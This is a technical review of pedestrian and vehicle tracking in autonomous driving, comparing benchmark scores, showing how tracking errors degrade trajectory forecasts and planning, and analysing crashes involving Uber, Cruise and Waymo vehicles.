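In November 2026, the highest HOTA on KITTI was 84.1% for cars and 54.9% for pedestrians. Part of this gap may reflect where researchers have put their effort, since none of the ten leading car trackers is among the 25 leading pedestrian trackers. The leading car entry lists no sensors or paper. BindTrack, which uses lidar, was second at 83.6%. The leading pedestrian entry, which also lists no paper, uses the car's GPS and motion sensors. OC-SORT, a 2022 tracker that needs only camera images, was still second for pedestrians at 54.7%.

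OC-SORT allows a fairer comparison because it appears in both lists. Its HOTA was 76.5% for cars, 22 points higher than for pedestrians. The detection part of the score was 77.3% for cars and 50.8% for pedestrians, and the association part was 76.4% for cars and 59.1% for pedestrians. On KITTI, too, finding pedestrians seems to be a larger problem than keeping their identities apart.

The gap is much smaller on nuScenes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking*, introduced DSC-Track, which matches objects partly by their positions relative to their neighbours. Teye, Maoz and Rottmann (2025), in *FutrTrack*, presented a query-based tracker that combines camera and lidar features, and compared it with many others. The table gives AMOTA on the nuScenes test set:

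| Tracker | Sensors | All classes | Cars | Pedestrians | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR (2023) | Cameras | 65.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 56.2% |
| DSC-Track (2025) | Lidar | 70.3% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 40.1% |
| FutrTrack (2025) | Cameras and lidar | 74.7% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 55.8% |
| NeMOT (2025) | Cameras and lidar | 77.9% | 86.7% | 86.1% | 62.5% |

Teye and colleagues list StreamPETR as also using lidar, apparently by mistake. *Fusion-Poly* (Wu, 2026) reports 76.5% for a newer tracker that combines cameras and lidar, which is no higher than NeMOT's score.

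FutrTrack scored 4.4 points higher than DSC-Track overall, although it scored two points lower on cars. Bicycles alone account for about half of the overall difference, because they count as much as cars in the average. A bicycle returns few lidar points, so camera images probably help more with bicycles than with cars. The trackers also use different detectors, so the table does not isolate the effect of the sensors.

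DSC-Track's MOTA on Waymo's validation recordings was 60.5% for vehicles, 61.1% for pedestrians and 60.9% for cyclists. It switched a pedestrian's identity 0.27 times per hundred true boxes. At Waymo's ten frames per second, that is about one switch for every 37 seconds that a pedestrian is in view.

The scoring rules probably explain part of the difference between KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI's scoring favours boxes that fit tightly in the image, while under nuScenes's rule a detection can match an object if its centre is within two metres of the true centre on the ground. Two metres is less than half the length of a car but more than three times the width of a pedestrian, so the nuScenes rule is far more lenient with pedestrians. A detection placed in the road can even count as correct for someone standing on the pavement.

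Scores on KITTI's validation videos, whose labels are public, need particular caution. Teye and colleagues list a HOTA of 95.2% for a tracker called LEGO, which scores 80.8% on KITTI's private test set. For FutrTrack, they report a HOTA of 94.6% and a detection score of 82.1%. Even with perfect association, that detection score would limit HOTA to √0.821 = 90.6%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or follow a different definition.

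### Why MOT16 scores are not comparable

On MOT16, losing a pedestrian for three seconds behind a van can count as 90 misses and one identity switch. nuScenes labels two frames per second, so the same loss can count as only about six misses. Waymo does not score boxes that contain no lidar points, so if the van hides her completely, only the identity switch counts.

The frame rate also changes the mix of errors. On TruckScenes, which has labels for two frames per second, the best tracker in Xu and colleagues' tests made 24,906 misses, 12,257 false alarms and 3,716 identity switches. Misses were 61% of its errors and switches 9%, compared with 93% and 2% for the MOT16 baseline TBD. The lower frame rate alone would tend to raise the share of switches, so this difference does not prove that the newer tracker is worse at keeping identities.

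The rules for a correct match also differ. MOT16's IoU threshold of 0.5 allows a box 0.6 metres wide to be 0.2 metres too far to one side, while nuScenes allows an error of 2 metres. KITTI's boxes and HOTA scores are closer to MOT16's, but KITTI excludes objects less than 25 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that removes adults more than 68 metres away.

### Faster traffic, worse weather and difficult light

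The tracker supplied with CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, had an AMOTA of 66.5% on the nuScenes validation set and 22.8% on the TruckScenes validation set. Poorer detection explains much of the drop. CenterPoint's average precision was 58% on nuScenes and 33% on TruckScenes, even though Xu and colleagues trained it for TruckScenes. Distance alone can't explain the result, because AMOTA was still only 28.1% for objects within 50 metres.

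Xu and colleagues also compared two stronger trackers using the same CenterPoint detections. MCTrack uses a Kalman filter, and their own RadarMOT adds radar measurements of speed to a similar filter. AMOTA varied widely with the conditions:

| Condition | MCTrack | RadarMOT |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 41.4% | 46.0% |
| Rain | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| Fog | 17.3% | 27.6% |
| Snow | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Illuminated | 33.0% | 38.8% |
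| Dark | 49.4% | 60.2% |
| Glare | 13.2% | 16.8% |

Both trackers scored higher in the dark than in good light. Darkness affects lidar little, but that can't explain an improvement of 16 to 21 points. The dark recordings must differ in some other way, perhaps in their traffic, their roads or the classes they contain. The fog and glare recordings may also differ in these ways, so their low scores don't show how much of the error the weather or light caused.

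### Changing the sensor data in the same scenes

Teye and colleagues avoided this problem by running FutrTrack on the same nuScenes scenes with one sensor missing. AMOTA on the validation set was 75.9% with every sensor, 68.1% without the rear-left camera, 64.2% without the front camera and 56.8% without lidar.

This tests tracking alone, because the detector kept all its sensors and the tracker received the same boxes. A real sensor failure would usually make the boxes worse too, so the loss would probably be greater. On the other hand, the score fell by almost 12 points without the front camera, even though lidar still covered the area ahead. The network may not have been trained with missing images, in which case training on such failures could reduce the loss.

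In another test of tracking on nuScenes, *E3-MOT* (2026) reports that AMOTA fell from 67.4% to 62.5% when sensors failed. The two losses can't be used to rank the trackers, because each loss depends on which sensor fails and whether the detector also loses that sensor's data.

*RESOLVE* (2026) uses roadside sensors to compare detectors and trackers at several lidar resolutions. This separates the effect of sparse points from differences between streets, although a roadside sensor has a different view from a sensor on a car.

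KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C cover more conditions by adding simulated effects such as fog, snow, strong sunlight and lost lidar points to existing recordings, but they test only detection. A drop in detection accuracy does not translate directly into a drop in tracking accuracy. A tracker can bridge the gaps if fog hides a pedestrian in every tenth frame, but it may delete her track if fog hides her for the same number of frames in a row. SHIFT, a dataset made in a driving simulator, has tracking labels and changes the weather and time of day gradually within a video, though its simulated people and sensors may behave differently from real ones.

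### What averages hide about rare, hidden and nearby people

An average over classes can look acceptable even when a tracker fails completely on one class. RadarMOT's overall AMOTA on TruckScenes is 33.3%, but it scored 53.6% for cars, 46.5% for pedestrians, 17.0% for bicycles and zero for buses. The other two trackers also scored zero for buses.

nuScenes has labels for wheelchair users and people with pushchairs, but its tracking score leaves them out. *NOVA* gives an idea of how trackers handle unfamiliar classes. On nuScenes classes held out as new, it raised AMOTA from an earlier method's 2.2% to 22.4%, which is still far below the scores for familiar classes.

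Hidden people can also go unscored. Waymo's rule about lidar points is reasonable for comparing lidar detectors, since no detector can find a person without any points. But the rule gives a tracker no credit for keeping track of a pedestrian while she is hidden behind a van, and no penalty for losing her until she reappears. nuScenes has visibility labels that could be used to measure how tracking changes as people become more hidden, but its standard tracking score does not separate results by visibility.

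Nearby pedestrians matter most for braking, but they may be a small share of the pedestrians in a test. If 20 of 1,000 pedestrian boxes are within ten metres of the car, a tracker that misses all 20 loses only two points of MOTA. Waymo's results can be split by distance, but the nearest band extends to 35 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 2.5 seconds. Xu and colleagues split results by distance but not by class, and Zhang and colleagues split them by class but not by distance, so neither gives a score for pedestrians close to the car.

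## How does a tracking error change what the car predicts and does?

A tracking error affects how a car drives only if it changes the predictions the planner uses for the area near the car's path. A missed detection can leave a pedestrian out of the plan, and a false detection can cause needless braking. A broken or switched track can make the car estimate the wrong speed and direction for a real person. Researchers have measured the effect on forecasts much more often than the effect on driving, and some of the driving results come from errors designed to cause a crash.

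### From each error to its consequence

If a pedestrian has no track, the car has no past motion from which to forecast her path, and the planner may treat the space she is walking into as free. One missed frame seldom has this effect, because the tracker carries her predicted position forward. Longer gaps are more serious. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) tested seven trackers on the same lidar detections, recorded by a mobile robot among pedestrians on a university campus. In 45% of cases, SimpleTrack (Pang and colleagues) kept reporting the right identity in roughly the right place through one second without detections. A tracker built for the study did so in 37% of cases, and the other five in less than 1%.

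A tracker can score well on identity even when its output has such gaps. Fast-Poly, one of the five, maintained a correct output through only about 0.2% of half-second gaps, but gave the person their old identity again after 79% of them. A planner relying on that output would usually have lacked a correct position for the person during part of the gap.

In a false alarm, the car detects an obstacle where the road is clear. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the nuScenes dataset in which the tracker AB3DMOT reported a nonexistent object for 19 seconds, 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at about 29 km/h.

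When a pedestrian's track fragments, the car can still account for her but lose her velocity history. If she is walking towards the road and her new track starts with a velocity of zero, as in SORT, a straight-line forecast predicts that she will stay on the pavement until further detections correct her velocity. The error is smaller if the detector estimates a velocity for each box, as the lidar detector CenterPoint does.

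An identity switch can create movement that never happened. Suppose Anna is standing at the kerb and Ben is standing one metre behind her. If Ben's track jumps to Anna, it records a one-metre step towards the road. Averaged over one second of history, that is a speed of 1 m/s, so a straight-line forecast puts Anna three metres into the road after three seconds. The car may brake for someone who is standing still. A switch can also hide real movement, which is more dangerous. If Anna walks past Ben into the road and the tracker attaches her detection to his stationary track, the forecast may keep her at the kerb.

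### What a short delay costs

The probation period for new tracks also adds to the distance a car needs to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and braking at 7 m/s² stops in v² / 2a = 13.9² / 14 = 13.8 metres. If the tracker waits three frames at 10 frames per second before reporting a pedestrian, the car travels another 13.9 × 0.3 = 4.2 metres before it brakes, for a total of 18 metres.

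The 4.2 metres matter a great deal because a braking car loses the most speed per metre just before it stops. The table assumes the pedestrian is 13.8 metres ahead when the detector first finds her.

| Delay before braking | Distance lost | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | Car just stops |
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 16 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 27 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 35 km/h |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 50 km/h |

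These figures leave out the time the rest of the software and the brakes need to respond. Kaul and colleagues allow 0.3 seconds for that, which would add another 4.2 metres.

Real trackers often take longer than three frames to settle. In Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados' tests, trackers had established between 39% and 56% of pedestrian tracks half a second after the first detection. A track counted as established only if a full second of uninterrupted, correct output followed, so the remaining tracks include some that started promptly and then broke. The tests used a robot in denser crowds than most cars meet.

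Reporting tracks sooner can increase the share that are false. After 0.2 seconds, Fast-Poly had established 45% of tracks and the study's own tracker 29%, but a slightly larger share of Fast-Poly's output was false. By 0.4 seconds, the two had established almost the same share of tracks.

### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

A probation period works best if false alarms are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely in the next frame. Suppose a roadside sign has a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But the sign looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so a false alarm is likely to recur. If each has a 90% chance of recurring, the chance of three in a row is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%. The probation period then removes less than a fifth of the false tracks, while adding just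 as much to the stopping distance.

Many trackers that calculate the probability that an object exists assume that missed detections are independent. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example from KITTI in which a detector lost a car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its dark surface absorbed the laser light. Suppose the tracker had put the car's probability of existence at 0.999, and the detector misses 5% of real cars. If the misses are independent, each one multiplies the odds of existence by 0.05, and after three the probability is only 0.11. But the later misses probably had the same cause as the first, so they add little evidence that the car has gone. A tracker that allows for this still puts the probability at 0.875, and is more likely to match the car correctly when the detector finds it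 again.

Repeated false alarms cause the opposite mistake. In another KITTI recording, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles produced a series of vehicle detections, each with a confidence of only about 15%. If a tracker treats false alarms as independent, four such detections mean either a real vehicle or four unrelated false alarms in the same place. The second explanation is so unlikely that the probability of a real vehicle rises to 0.998 in Motro and Ghosh's simplified calculation.

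Their remedy is to also track suspected false objects, and to treat an object as more likely to be real if it moves or remains visible from different angles. On ten KITTI recordings, this raised multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) from 81.4% to 86.6% with a strong lidar detector and from 60.6% to 74.7% with a weaker one. Allowing for persistent misses added only 0.2 and 1.3 points, perhaps because the tracker already accounted for occlusion separately.

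### Injected switches and a real tracker

*Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard, 2021) tests whether forecasting models benefit from tracking at all. The researchers trained three models on driving data from Lyft. Each model received one second of history at 10 frames per second and predicted the next five seconds.

The control model received a map marked with the past positions of all objects but not their identities, so it could still infer some motion from the pattern of positions. The track-based model received the same map with each past position linked to the object's present one. The hybrid model combined the control's map with a separate summary of each object's tracked movement.

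The table gives forecasting errors in metres. The average error is the mean distance between predicted and true positions over the five seconds, and the final error is the distance at the end. "Perfect" means the tracks supplied with the dataset, and "real" means the output of a tracker that had won a nuScenes competition.

| Model | Average error, perfect tracks | Average error, real tracks | Final error, perfect tracks | Final error, real tracks |
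|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no identities | 1.379 | 1.379 | 2.577 | 2.577 |
| Track-based | 1.328 | 1.478 | 2.556 | 3.013 |
| Hybrid | 1.345 | 1.485 | 2.552 | 2.987 |

Perfect tracks reduced the average error by 3.7% and 2.5% compared with the control, but they reduced the final error by only about 1%. With the real tracker, the average error was 7% to 8% higher than the control's, and the final error was 16% to 17% higher.

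The paper's text emphasises smaller losses because it splits the error by direction. The error along the object's direction of travel, which mostly reflects a wrong speed, was about 2% higher than the control's. The sideways error, which could put a vehicle's predicted position in the wrong lane, was 6% higher for the track-based model and 7% higher for the hybrid.

Identities were most useful in crowds, where trackers are also more likely to get them wrong. Among objects moving faster than 3 m/s, a neighbour within four metres raised the control's average error by 12.6%, while the track-based model's error rose by 8.8% with perfect tracks. With the real tracker, the track-based model did worse than the control in these crowded scenes, with an error of 2.18 metres compared with 2.06.

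Trabelsi and colleagues also injected identity switches into the perfect tracks, giving each track a 0% to 20% chance of a switch. The control became more accurate than both tracking models at a chance of about 0.8%, and the tracking models got much worse above 2%. Longer switches did more harm. At a chance of 1%, switches lasting one frame raised the hybrid model's average error from 1.345 to 1.485 metres. The paper reports losses of 35.5% for switches lasting two frames and 59.1% for those lasting to the end of the scene.

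The 0.8% threshold is hard to apply to a real tracker. If switches affected only 1% of forecasts, each affected forecast would have to worsen by 14 metres on average to raise the overall error by 0.14 metres. An increase that large seems implausible for a single wrong frame, so the switches were probably more frequent than the stated chance suggests.

Yu and Zhou (2021), in *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos*, found a much larger loss with SORT on drone videos of pedestrians. Their forecaster had an average error of 1.18 when given true tracks. With SORT's tracks, the error was close to 1.18 only for the best-tracked people, who were less than 10% of the total. For people whose tracks were mostly correct, the forecasting error was roughly 1.18 plus the error in their past positions. People are tiny in drone videos and the detector was weak, so a car's tracker should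 do better.

Rebuilding the tracks by linking detections whose forecasts agreed cut identity switches from 3,611 to 1,246 and raised the share of people matched to a track from 46.0% to 53.7%. It also discarded tracks too short to produce a forecast, and total misses rose from 45,159 to 47,242. A car using this method might get steadier forecasts but lose some people who had just appeared.

### Forecasting when identities are missing

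A forecaster can also work without identities. *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places the detections from each past frame on a map of the lanes. Starting from an object's present position, speed and direction, the model works backwards through these maps to estimate where the object came from. It then uses the reconstructed path to predict several possible futures.

They tested it on Argoverse 2, a driving dataset, and compared it with QCNet, a forecaster that normally uses tracks. The best-of-six error is the final error of the most accurate of six forecasts. The miss rate is the share of cases in which that forecast ends more than two metres from the true position.

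| Forecaster | Best-of-six final error | Final error of single forecast | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet, perfect tracks | 1.29 m | 4.30 m | 16% |
| QCNet, identities removed | 3.23 m | 11.59 m | 52% |
| QCNet, retrained without identities | 1.49 m | 5.16 m | 21% |
| HiMAP, no identities | 1.33 m | 4.61 m | 17% |

HiMAP's final error was 11% lower than the retrained QCNet's by either measure. Its miss rate was also lower by four percentage points, or about a fifth, which the paper reports as a 4% improvement.

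Retraining QCNet helped more than replacing it, so much of the original drop in performance came from giving the model a kind of input that was missing from its training data. The same mismatch may also explain part of the drop in the 2021 experiments, if those models were trained only on perfect tracks.

Xu and colleagues also measured how long a new track takes to become useful. QCNet needed 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of new history before its forecasts were better than HiMAP's. In that time, vehicles in the dataset travelled 10.7 metres on average, and fast ones travelled more than 30. This is a direct estimate of how much fragmentation harms forecasting, but not of its other effects.

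The test removed identities without adding the misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes that usually accompany a tracking failure. Each detection also kept its velocity, so a system that relies on its tracker for velocity would lose more.

### Passing on the tracker's uncertainty

Most forecasters treat the past track as exact. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the forecaster a position and an estimate of how uncertain it is. The position is uncertain because the detector may have placed the box badly or the tracker may have chosen the wrong detection.

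Suppose two detections could belong to Anna, one at 10 metres with a weight of 0.7 and one at 11 metres with a weight of 0.3. Their weighted mean is 10.3 metres. If each detection has a variance of 0.04, the total variance is:

0.04 + 0.7 × (10 − 10.3)² + 0.3 × (11 − 10.3)² = 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25

The standard deviation is therefore 0.5 metres. Ignoring the uncertainty about which detection is Anna's would give 0.2 metres, and the forecaster would give the position too much weight.

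A real tracker's errors often drift gradually from frame to frame, which is particularly harmful because drift resembles movement. If an error grows by 3 centimetres per frame at 10 frames per second, it adds 0.3 m/s to the object's apparent speed. One training method adds drifting errors to the tracks and trains the forecaster to match the predictions of a second model that receives the clean tracks.

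This reduced the best-of-20 final error of the SingularTrajectory forecaster from 1.46 to 0.89 metres on BoT-SORT tracks from a fixed street camera in Oxford. Smoothing the tracks with a Kalman filter reduced it only to 1.25 metres. All these versions received the uncertainty estimates, so the gain came mainly from the training. A separate comparison found that supplying the estimates also helped. Without the second model, training with drifting errors gave a final error of 1.02 metres, compared with 1.15 for independent errors.

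The new method also made the forecasts' uncertainty estimates more realistic. Another forecaster, VISTA, draws regions that should contain the person's true position 95% of the time. When VISTA was trained on clean tracks, its regions did so only 26% of the time. The new method raised this to 86%, but it also enlarged the regions from 0.8 to 8 square metres. A car that avoided each entire region would have to drive much more cautiously.

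The method does not handle missing observations or identity switches that have already happened. Da Silva Martins and colleagues did not test it on driving data or with a planner.

### From a worse forecast to a collision

A larger forecasting error does not always change the plan. If a pedestrian will be nine metres from the car's lane and the forecast puts her at eight, the planner can ignore her either way. But for a pedestrian at the kerb, an error of half a metre may determine whether the car brakes.

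Some errors strengthen the right decision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives the example of a traffic cone that might or might not be in the car's way. With accurate perception, the planner rates braking as the better choice because the risk is too high. If a perception error makes a collision seem almost certain, the planner favors braking even more strongly, so the car still brakes.

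Researchers have to run the planner to find which errors change its plan. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) compared how one planner behaved with perfect inputs and with realistic simulated errors. In the examples shown, the planner avoided every collision with perfect inputs, but with the simulated errors it chose paths that hit other road users, including a pedestrian. Tests that assume perfect perception would have missed these failures. Because the examples illustrate cases where the planner failed, they don't show how often such collisions happen.

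*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) comes closer to real driving because it ran Apollo, a complete driving system, with its own perception software in simulation. Of 1,200 simulated drives, eight ended in a collision and three in an unnecessary stop or at the wrong destination. In one collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian only 45% of the time during the last four seconds, and steadily only from about half a second before impact. At 50 km/h, a car travels seven metres in half a second, about half the distance it needs to stop. Because the method searched for difficult scenes, these results don't estimate how often Apollo would crash in ordinary traffic.

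Other studies construct the worst errors they can. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) looked for errors that would defeat a planner while detection scores stayed high. In a right turn, shifting the positions and directions of vehicles at the start and adding a few misses (0.074%) just before the collision was enough, even though the planner had been tuned to cope with typical perception errors. *EMPERROR* (2024) used a learned model of detector errors to keep the errors plausible, and still found some that made the planner accelerate without reason. A high average detection score therefore can't rule out a collision, but these searches don't show how often ordinary errors combine to cause one.

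### Scores that weight errors by their consequences

Standard metrics give many dangerous errors the same score as harmless ones. If a detector places the truck ahead half a metre too close in one frame and half a metre too far away in another, the IoU is the same in both frames. The second error is more dangerous because the planner uses a gap larger than the real one.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that rewards boxes for covering the whole object as seen from the car and for not placing its near side too far away. In closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next, mean average precision tracked collision rates with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.81 for the standard nuScenes detection score and 0.93 when that score was combined with the paper's own. The collision rate of SparseDrive, a learned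 model that covers both perception and planning, fell by nearly 30% when it was trained with a related measure that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a metric that penalises a system for missing objects in zones where a collision is possible and also accounts for how long it took to detect them. The metric can score trackers as well as detectors.

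Kaul and colleagues translate each error into braking. For a missed object, they calculate the deceleration the car would need to avoid it. If the object is stationary and R metres ahead, and the car travels at speed v and takes t seconds to react, this is:

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

A car travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake firmly, at 3.7 m/s², to stop in time for an object 30 metres ahead. If the tracker misses the object until it is 20 metres ahead, the car must brake at 6.1 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. The score for a miss is the highest deceleration required while the miss lasts.

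For a false alarm, the score is the average braking it would require multiplied by its duration. The 19-second false object scored 7.2 m/s, equivalent to 26 km/h of needless slowing. The score is an index rather than a measured loss of speed, because the recorded car did not respond to the error. The highest score in the study, 200 m/s, exceeds the top speed of any road car.

Systems can rank differently once the duration of their errors is counted. On nuScenes cars, CenterPoint produced 40,172 false tracks and AB3DMOT only 36,239, but AB3DMOT's total score for needless braking was about 50% higher because its false tracks required more braking on average. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, had a total about 90% lower than either of them. However, it missed more cars, and its total for missed cars was the highest of the three. A team that looked only at needless braking would therefore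 choose the system with the most dangerous misses, at least at the confidence cut-off Kaul and colleagues used.

Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the study's thresholds for concern. Even errors above the thresholds were often harmless, because the score calculation ignores lanes and assumes other vehicles might swerve. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars with critical scores were outside the autonomous car's path, with a median sideways distance of more than 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose which errors to examine further, not to replace closed-loop tests.

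## What do crash investigations show about these failures on the road?

In the best-documented crashes, the car had usually detected the person or vehicle before hitting it, and the software went wrong in what it did next. Occlusion contributed to several of these crashes, and a continuing inquiry into Tesla concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. A change of shape clearly mattered in only one case, when the rear section of an articulated bus hid its front section from the car behind.

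### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go. The distances in the table are calculated from the recorded speeds.

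| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 102 m | Unknown (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 82 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
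| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software normally based its forecasts on an object's class and past positions, but whenever it reclassified the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions. Each change therefore had much the same effect as giving her a new identity, and the new forecast usually treated her as stationary.

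Besides losing the woman's tracking history, the software predicted her path wrongly. When its classification of her stayed the same for a moment, it assumed that she would follow the lane as a vehicle or bicycle would, although she was walking across it. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk.

A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough room to stop. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) needs about 42 metres to stop, and at that moment it was 48 metres from the point of impact. When the software did predict a collision, only 22 metres remained.

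Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software held back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. After that second, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

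The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it predicted the collision, building up to that rate at the faster pace Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. This calculation ignores any delay in the brakes, but it suggests the emergency rules added considerably to the harm from the poor forecasts.

Darkness is a poor explanation for the crash. Street lights lit the dry road, and both radar and lidar detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Poor light may have made the cameras less useful for classifying her, but every classification in the published timeline came from radar or lidar. The unusual outline of a person pushing a bicycle may also have made her harder to classify, though the NTSB did not establish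 this.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own replay of the sensor data, the new version recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version included other changes too, so the result does not show how much keeping past positions would have helped on its own.

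According to Green's *Death By Uber 4*, the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber, the state of Arizona and the pedestrian as contributing factors. Green objects that 72 routine trips along the same route made the operator's loss of vigilance inevitable. Whoever was responsible, a count of perception failures based only on official probable causes would leave this crash out.

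### Cruise and the articulated bus, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Autoblog (2023) reported a car speed of about 10 mph, moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 3 April with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes how the crash happened. The car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid its front section. The bus then slowed, but the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and pull the rear section with it, so the car braked too late.

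Occlusion contributed to this crash, but the rear section of the bus, which the car was about to hit, remained visible. The car relied more on an outdated estimate of the hidden section's motion than on its observations of the rear section. If the bus was moving at 4.5 m/s and began to brake at 1.5 m/s², after two seconds it would be three metres behind its position in a constant-speed forecast, a large error for a car following closely.

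Modelling the two sections as joined is sensible, but either section's motion can then be used to estimate the other's. If the rear section is slowing down, the front one must be too, so the system could have used the visible rear section to correct its estimate for the hidden front one.

The faulty software had been in use since 12 January. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems two days after the collision and reported no other collisions with the same cause.

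### Waymo and the towed pickup, December 2023

Waymo's software also misjudged a pair of joined vehicles. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. According to Waymo (2024), the tow was improper and the pickup stayed at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. Waymo told the police about two collisions that day.

Waymo, quoted in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, said its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. The company began updating its fleet on 20 December and filed a recall in February 2024 after discussions with NHTSA.

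This explanation does not involve occlusion, lighting or a change of shape. The pickup was rigid, and the software must have detected it to predict its motion. The likely problem is the assumption that a vehicle travels roughly in the direction it points. If a pickup moves at 10 m/s while pointing 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, a forecast based on where it points will be 3.4 metres off to the side after one second. That is about the width of a lane, so an occupied lane could look free.

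### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 at 9:29 pm, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis along with a law firm's review of how Cruise had dealt with regulators.

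The Cruise car had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute. She entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software compared each path only with the Cruise car's own route and did not check whether the Nissan might hit her.

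The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She went onto the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and within a second the Cruise car was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. She landed face down in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was 6.55 metres from the point of contact. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified object in the road, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

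Exponent calculated that a braking command at 0.78 seconds would just have avoided contact, but it also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because a car that reacted to the first collision would have had another 2.1 seconds to start braking. The conclusion fits a human driver better, since Exponent assumes that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

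Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car could have avoided the pedestrian and criticises it for behaving as if it had forgotten her just after another vehicle hit her a few feet away. He also notes that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived.

Occlusion mattered most at the moment of impact. The woman was now so close that the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view, and only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, remained visible. The software used its latest track of her to determine where the collision had occurred. Because that track was inaccurate, the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

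After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed stopped. Its software had classified this collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software did not accept that location as a place to pull over. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph.

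A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because it registered a fault in one wheel's rotation. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

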